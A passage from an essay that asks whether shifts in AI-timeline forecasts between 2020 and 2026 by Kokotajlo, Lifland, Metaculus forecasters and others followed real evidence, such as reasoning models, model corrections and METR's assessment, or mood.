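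The apparent fall in Kokotajlo's median from 2050 to 2030 during 2020 mixes different milestones. The 2050 figure is a guess based on his forecast of human-level AI by 2040, and the 2030 figure was for a "point of no return". In August 2026 the project clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so we should expect a forecast that allows for deliberate pauses to give later dates.

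### Which changes had evidence behind them?

Forecasters shortened their timelines in late 2024 and early 2025 after a clear technical advance. Reasoning models raised scores on difficult tests within months, and a Metaculus median moved 20 months earlier, a moderate response. Statements from company leaders may have contributed, but the technical advance is enough to explain the shift.

Lifland's shift to later dates in 2025 also has a traceable cause. He and his colleagues found errors in their model, some with critics' help, and then built a new one that gave later dates. These corrections count as learning, even though the corrected dates soon looked too late. Kokotajlo's move in August is harder to assess because the record includes a conversation but not the argument that persuaded him.

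Much of the increase in Metaculus's timelines in 2025 remains unexplained. The passage of time accounts for perhaps a year of it, and new participants account for an unknown part of the rest. Reasoning training had improved a narrower range of abilities than people hoped, but growth in the main capability index hadn't slowed, and Metaculus forecasters don't have to give reasons. If mood substantially moved any of these forecasts, it most likely moved this one, though the forecast would have changed in the same way if many people had independently decided that benchmarks were a worse guide to real work than they had thought.

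Most of the shortening in 2026 followed identifiable evidence. In spring, this was longer time horizons, useful coding agents and fast revenue growth. In November, it was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues name as the biggest single source of their revision that month. It is still unclear whether they moved by the right amount. Kokotajlo's lower threshold in April was a personal judgement, and thezvi, who had read the same METR report and also shortened his timeline, still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 percent and worried that others were going too far.
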